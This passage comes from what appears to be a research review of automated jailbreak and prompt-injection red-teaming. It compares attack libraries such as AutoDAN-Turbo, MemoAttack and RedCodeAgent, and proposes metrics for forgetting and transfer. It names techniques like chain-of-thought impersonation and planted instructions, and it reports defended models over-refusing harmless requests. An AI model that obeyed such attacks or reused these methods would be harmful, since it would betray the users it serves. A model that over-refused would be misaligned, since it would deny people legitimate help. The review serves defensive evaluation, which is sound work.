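The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a part, because if the categories are broad enough, every attack is a combination of old parts. One of GPT-Red's strongest attacks imitates the target's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wallace and colleagues describe the attack as new, though another group discovered it at about the same time. One could also call it a form of impersonation, which is one of the oldest tricks in the field.

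GPT-5.1 had substantial training against prompt injection, but it resisted only 5.2% of a set of these chain-of-thought attacks. The attacks were probably strong examples, since they came from an attacker that specialised in them. Even so, their resemblance to older forms of impersonation evidently gave GPT-5.1 little protection. GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%.

If the hypothesis is right, defenders should train on combinations as well as single attacks. The number of combinations grows quickly, since ten parts make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. A developer could train the model on some pairs and test it on the others to see whether it has learned to recognise the parts or only the combinations it was trained on.

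### What a library offers the defender

A developer can rerun stored attacks on every new version of a model to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. Software engineers call this regression testing. It addresses the main danger in the three-attack example, because the stored attacks still include role-play after the attacker has stopped using it.

OpenAI does something similar. One of its test sets for GPT-5.6 is a large collection of attacks from past self-play runs and from untrained attackers. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on this set and on the five other sets of direct prompt injections. But several models came between those two, so GPT-5.6 could be much better than GPT-5.1 and still lack a defence that GPT-5.5 had. To detect forgetting, a developer has to compare each version with the one just before it and look at each kind of attack separately.

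A model can pass these tests and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Wang and colleagues' original defender blocked almost everything in five of the six sets of known attacks, but their trained attacker still got past it on 73% of the goals. The attacker had eight tries per goal, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for results on the stored attacks to reliably predict how often the attacker succeeds.

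A library can also provide training data, as in CEMMA, but an attack used for training is no longer a fair test. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some task types entirely, including coding with an AI agent. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks.

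### What the defender risks

A defender that trains on stored attacks may learn to recognise those attacks without becoming safer in general. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) makes this criticism of defences that adjust a model's internal activity when they detect a jailbreak. Developers usually fit these defences to a fixed set of attacks, so the defences can fail on attacks that look different.

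Attackers can overfit too. Padmakumar and colleagues got the best results on their training goals after three passes through the data, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. If a developer tests a model with such an attacker, the success rate may fall because the attacker has become too specialised, even though the model is no safer.

The other main risk is that the defender starts to refuse harmless requests. Shi and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-VL-8B with and without AdaShield, a defensive instruction that a developer adds when the model is in use.

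| Version | Success rate of attacks not used in training | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Original model with AdaShield | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 7.7% | 0% |
| Trained on fixed attacks, with AdaShield | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| CEMMA | 2.5% | 0% |
| CEMMA with AdaShield | 1.3% | 7.5% |

Neither form of training caused refusals of harmless requests by itself. When combined with AdaShield, training on fixed attacks led the model to refuse 40% of them, probably 16 out of 40, while CEMMA led it to refuse 7.5%, or three out of 40. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is better evidence for the evolving archive than the attack success rates are. But the harmless requests came from the same collection as the harmless training data, so the model might refuse other kinds of harmless requests more often.

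Training can also damage a defender's other abilities without changing its average score. Wang and colleagues report that their defender's average on tests of general ability stayed at about 56% through both rounds, while its score fell from 75% to 68% on school-level maths problems and from 60% to 54% on following instructions. Gains elsewhere, including on one of the two coding tests, offset these losses. Wang and colleagues also included XSTest, a standard test of unnecessary refusals, in the training data, so it was no longer an independent check.

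OpenAI's reward for finishing the original task partly solves the problem, because a defender that refuses too readily scores badly during training. But the reward protects only the kinds of task that appear in training, so a developer still needs a separate set of harmless requests.

### Should researchers publish their attacks?

A published library would let other developers run the same regression tests, but it would also give attackers a set of working methods. The researchers who built these systems have handled this in different ways.

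Wang and colleagues released their code and printed examples of successful prompts. Shi and colleagues also released code, but in the paper they removed the explicit instructions for evading safety measures from the templates that CEMMA uses to write new prompts. They ask people to use the system only in controlled settings. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse their method but argue that developers benefit more from knowing about it.

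Removing the prompts from a paper gives limited protection if the paper still explains the method. GPT-4o initially resisted extracting jailbreak strategies from papers, but Wang and colleagues easily got it to do so by presenting the work as research. Fang and colleagues found with Jailbreak Foundry that AI agents can often rebuild an attack from the paper alone.

Wallace and colleagues print several of GPT-Red's attacks alongside responses in which GPT-5.6 ignores them. Waiting to publish an attack until the newest model resists it is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect people who still use older models. In the same examples, models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 follow the planted instructions.

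A developer can remove the most dangerous entries from an attack library before sharing it, or publish only the success rate for each type of attack. Trained attacker models are harder to share safely because their skills are spread across the weights, so a developer can't simply delete a dangerous one before release.

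## How can forgetting and progress be measured?

An attack library can improve against the newest target model while getting worse against older ones, and a single attack success rate won't show this. Continual learning researchers handle the same problem by testing a system on every task after each stage of learning. A red team can do the same by testing its library against every target model after each update.

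### A grid of stages and targets

Suppose a red team's library learns from three targets in turn. After each stage, the team freezes the library and measures its attack success rate (ASR) on all three targets, including any the library hasn't learned from yet. The numbers below are made up.

| Library | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 35% | 18% |
| After stage 1 | 80% | 45% | 20% |
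| After stage 2 | 74% | 72% | 30% |
| After stage 3 | 70% | 69% | 60% |

Let R(i, j) be the ASR on target j after stage i, with R(0, j) for the empty library, and let T be the number of targets. Backward transfer compares the final ASR on each earlier target with the ASR just after the library learned from it:

backward transfer = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1.

The library lost 10 points on target 1 and 3 points on target 2, so its backward transfer is −6.5 points. Forward transfer compares the ASR on each new target, just before the library learns from it, with the ASR of an empty library:

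forward transfer = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j)], for j = 2 to T.

The head start is 10 points on target 2 and 12 on target 3, for an average of +11.

One cell that these formulas don't use, the 20% on target 3 after stage 1, shows that the first stage gave the library a head start of only two points on that target. The other ten points came from learning on target 2, perhaps because targets 2 and 3 share weaknesses.

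Backward transfer means little without the final average, because a library that never learns anything new can also avoid forgetting. If the team had frozen the library after stage 1, its results would have stayed at 80%, 45% and 20%, with a backward transfer of zero. But its final average would have been 48%, compared with 66% for the library that kept learning.

### When a stronger target looks like a forgetful library

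The fall from 80% to 70% on target 1 is forgetting only if nothing else changed. If the developer patched target 1 after the first stage, the ASR could fall by the same ten points even though the library lost nothing. A stricter judge or a smaller query budget could also lower the ASR, while a more lenient judge or a larger budget could hide real forgetting.

The team therefore needs frozen copies of the old targets, and the same judge and budget throughout. Open-weight models are the easiest to freeze because anyone can download them. Outsiders can't freeze a commercial model and may lose access when the developer withdraws it.

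A simple control is to save the library after each stage and rerun the saved copies at the end. If the stage 1 library still reaches about 80% on target 1 while the current one reaches 70%, the current library has lost something. If both reach 70%, the target or another part of the test has changed.

The team can then look for the cause by running every entry on the goals the current library no longer solves. If an entry still works, the library has kept the attack but the search doesn't find it within the budget. If none works, the system may have deleted the useful entry or spoiled it in a merge.

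Small test sets make all of these measures unreliable. With 50 goals per cell, the −6.5 points in the example would have a standard error of about 6.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 goals per cell, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, but the 11 filled cells would take up to 44,000 calls at ten calls per goal, and a grid for ten targets would take up to 436,000. Both standard errors treat the cells as independent samples, and comparing results goal by goal would usually reduce them.

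### The missing cell

No published red-teaming study appears to fill in such a grid for an attack library. Wallace and colleagues came closest when they tested each saved version of their trained attacker against each saved defender. But the defenders were successive versions from one self-play experiment, and the attacker had no library.

Liu and colleagues measured three of the four cells in a two-stage grid for an attack library. They built their AutoDAN-Turbo library by attacking Llama-2-7B. With Gemma-7B as the attacker, the library reached 33.0% on Llama-2-7B and 50.6% on Llama-3-8B. Further learning on Llama-3-8B raised the result on that model to 54.7% and expanded the library from 21 entries to 29. They didn't report the 29-entry library's result on Llama-2-7B, which is needed to calculate backward transfer. Calculating forward transfer would also require a run on Llama-3-8B with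 an empty library.

### AutoDAN-Turbo in four papers

Without a grid, comparing published results doesn't work as a way to track progress. For example, four papers report AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR, and the figures for individual targets range from 1.6% on Claude 2.1 to 100% on Orca 2 7B, a small open model.

| Source | ASR | Targets | Goals | Judge of success | Attempts or calls per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
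| Liu and colleagues | 57.7% on average | Eight, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 Turbo | 400 from HarmBench | HarmBench's own classifier | Up to 150 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67–96% on three others | Four | 240 from HarmBench | GPT-4o | 3 to 258 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | 75.3–81.3% | Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1 and Qwen3.5 | 150 from AdvBench | Nemotron 3 Super, top score only | Up to 80 |
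| *JailbreakSkill* | 33.6% on AdvBench, 29.6% on HarmBench | Eight, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 | 520 and 400 | GPT-4o, top score only | Up to 10 |

The choice of targets explains much of the range. In the first paper's main test alone, the ASR runs from 34.3% on Llama-2-7B to 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a Gemma-7B attacker, which averaged 56.4% on the original eight targets and 76.2% on a longer list of 29, with nothing else changed. The 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also consistent with their results, since the same version reached 3.0% on Claude 2 and 1.6% on Claude 2.1.

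Results on similar targets agree surprisingly well. Three of the papers tested AutoDAN-Turbo with HarmBench goals on a 70-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family, and it reached 67.2%, 67% and 71.0%. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the judges and budgets differed and each paper used a different release of the model.

The call budget matters more for AutoDAN-Turbo than for most methods. It gained more than any rival method when the limit rose from ten calls to 30. It also makes its first attempt at every goal without the library, and that attempt uses a tenth of a ten-call budget but less than 1% of a 150-call budget.

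Preparation also differed. Liu and colleagues ran a warm-up and then five passes through the test goals. Zhang and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo after its warm-up, with a much larger attacker model. The main text of *JailbreakSkill* doesn't specify whether AutoDAN-Turbo had a warm-up. If it didn't, the 33.6% and 29.6% measure its performance with a nearly empty library.

These differences can reverse the ranking of two methods. On AdvBench, AutoDAN-Turbo scored 21 to 29 points higher than TAP in the MemoAttack experiments but 37 points lower in the JailbreakSkill experiments. A red team that changed its protocol between stages could see score changes several times larger than the forgetting it was trying to measure.

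### Learning and testing on the same goals

Liu and colleagues built and tested their library on the same 400 goals, which is reasonable for a red team that wants to solve as many goals as possible from a fixed list. The ASR fell by less than 4% on goals from other collections, so reusing old prompts seemed to explain little of the result.

But the goals in the four other collections may have been easier. In the JailbreakSkill experiments, AutoDAN-Turbo scored four points higher on AdvBench, one of the four, than on HarmBench, and TAP scored 16 points higher. Easier goals could hide part of the library's advantage on familiar ones. The 50 warm-up goals came from the PAIR experiments, which also drew on AdvBench, so a few of the supposedly unseen goals may not have been new.

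A cleaner test would be to build one library on half of the HarmBench goals and a second on the other half, then run both on all the goals. Each goal would be tested with one library built on it and one built without it, so differences in goal difficulty would cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues shuffled AdvBench, set aside 100 goals for building MemoAttack's first library and tested on 150 others. But AdvBench contains near-duplicate goals, and a random split puts some of them on both sides. Of its 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, about five would be used to build the library and about seven to test it. It would be better to group similar goals first and keep each group on one side of the split.

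The seven entries that *JailbreakSkill* tested on other models give some idea of how much a change of goals affects their results. The entries averaged 36.2% against their original targets on new goals from the benchmarks that produced them, and 29.1% on 55 goals from a third collection, JailbreakBench. Their averages on the two other models each fell by about five points. Individual entries changed much more, and in both directions. "Forensic" fell from 41.3% to 12.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while "metaframeantagonist" rose from 33.9% to 49.1% on GPT-5.4.

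### False successes become false lessons

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare estimate of how often a library stores a failed attack as a success. The system attacks coding agents (AI agents that write and run programs) and stores its successful attacks in a memory. On one benchmark, a language model judged whether the target had written working malware. Human reviewers agreed with 90.5% of the apparent successes, so nearly one in ten of the successes that could enter the memory was false. In most of the false successes, the target had written incomplete code or only an outline.

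For another benchmark, Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by running the target's code in a sealed test environment, where a script checked the result. If the task was to delete a protected file, for example, the script checked whether the file was gone. Few jailbreak goals can be checked this way, because most are requests for text.

The danger is greater when the same judge decides what to store and how well the library performs. An entry that exploits a blind spot in the judge then enters the library by mistake and also counts as a success in the test. MemoAttack and JailbreakSkill each use one judge for both purposes. Liu and colleagues used Gemma to guide the search and HarmBench's classifier for the final score, which is safer. This has a smaller drawback, because the search stops if Gemma wrongly reports a success, and the goal then counts as a failure even though another attempt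 might have solved it.

Larger budgets magnify the problem, so a judge that is accurate enough for ten attempts may not be accurate enough for 80. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, as in an earlier example, and its errors are independent, a goal that the attacker never achieves has an 80% chance of counting as a success within 80 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues had three outside experts check their judge on 100 responses. On a scale of 1 to 10, the judge came within one point of the experts' average on 92 of them and tended to score slightly lower. The agreement is impressive, but the sample had ten responses for each score, and MemoAttack counts only a 10 as success. Even if the experts had agreed with all ten of the top scores, up to 26% of such scores could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Checking 100 top-scoring responses would be a much better test of the attack success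 rate.

A library could also improve considerably on a graded score while its ASR stayed the same. Besides the ASR of 57.7%, Liu and colleagues report that AutoDAN-Turbo's responses averaged 0.25 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. If both figures cover the same responses, the successful ones averaged at most 0.43, even if every failure scored zero, so many "successes" were evidently vague or unconvincing.

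### What a head start costs

A system must make calls to build a library before the library can reduce the number of calls it needs. MemoAttack made 1,145 attempts to build its first library. These made up 54% of all its attempts after 50 test goals, but only 17% after 400.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many goals the team has. TAP averaged 54.3 attempts per goal on Qwen3.5, so it would use about 540 attempts on a test of only ten goals. MemoAttack would use about 1,300 on the same test.

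If the library has to start over for each new target, the initial attempts must be repeated each time. Building three separate libraries this way would take 3,435 attempts before any testing began. One library that carried over would avoid most of those attempts, so forward transfer affects how many attempts red-teaming needs as well as its success rate.

Liu and colleagues instead accounted for preparation by giving the competing methods the same total number of iterations as AutoDAN-Turbo. This is fair for a single test, but it leaves out the benefit of having the library available afterwards. Reporting preparation and testing separately would let readers calculate the total for their own number of goals and targets. The unit also has to be the same, but MemoAttack's attempts include prompts that never reached the target, while Zhou and colleagues count all language model calls.

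Averages can mislead even when the unit is the same. Zhang and colleagues compared MemoAttack with AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen3.5 in three ways:

| Goals included in the average | MemoAttack | AutoDAN-Turbo | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's own successes | 12.1 | 15.1 | 20% |
| Goals that both methods solved | 11.7 | 14.6 | 20% |
| All goals, with failures counted as 80 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 39% |

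The first average favors a method that solves only easy goals. The second compares the methods on equal terms but ignores the goals that only one of them solved. The third is closest to the resources a red team actually uses, because failed searches use resources too.

### Does the order of tasks matter?

In continual learning, the order of tasks can change how much a system forgets. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of order on RedCodeAgent, using 27 risk scenarios with 30 test cases each. The agent's memory started empty and kept every successful attack, and the agent could consult the three most relevant ones before each new case.

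In one version, the agent worked through one scenario at a time, with a separate memory for each. In another, it worked through all 810 cases in random order with a shared memory. A third version used the same random order without memory. The table shows the ASR on two coding agents.

| Version | OpenCodeInterpreter | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario at a time, separate memories | 72.47% | 75.93% |
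| Random order, shared memory | 70.25% | 77.78% |
| Random order, no memory | 61.23% | 68.02% |

The memory clearly helped by nine or ten points. Random order with a shared memory produced 18 fewer successes on one target and 15 more on the other, and either difference could easily be due to chance. Guo and colleagues conclude that order has little effect.

However, the experiment both shared the memory and randomized the order, so one change might have helped while the other hurt. Running the scenarios one at a time with a shared memory would separate the two effects.

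The design of the memory may also explain why order made so little difference. The agent searches for similar scenarios, so most of what it retrieves probably comes from the current scenario. The tenth case from a scenario always follows nine others from that scenario, whether they came immediately before or hundreds of cases earlier. Because the memory deletes nothing, any successes among those nine are still there. A library with limited room might have discarded them by then.

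Guo and colleagues also tried starting the memory with 36 successful attacks. The ASR on OpenCodeInterpreter was 70.86%, slightly below the 72.47% without them. This doesn't show that earlier experience is useless, because the figure covers all 810 cases, and the initial attacks matter mostly in the first few cases of each scenario, before the agent has successes of its own. Forward transfer avoids this problem because it measures the ASR before any learning on the new target.

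In another of their experiments, new attacks may have interfered with old ones. When they gave the agent eight attack tools instead of five, its ASR on the same target fell from 72.47% to 69.04%. A gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. If the drop is real, the extra tools led the agent to choose worse attacks, even though the original five tools were still available.

None of these runs changed the target partway through, so they don't show whether the order of targets matters. A library built against an easy target first may fill up with attacks that fail on harder ones, or it may gain basic methods that can be refined later. With three targets, a red team could try all six orders and compare the final rows of the grids.
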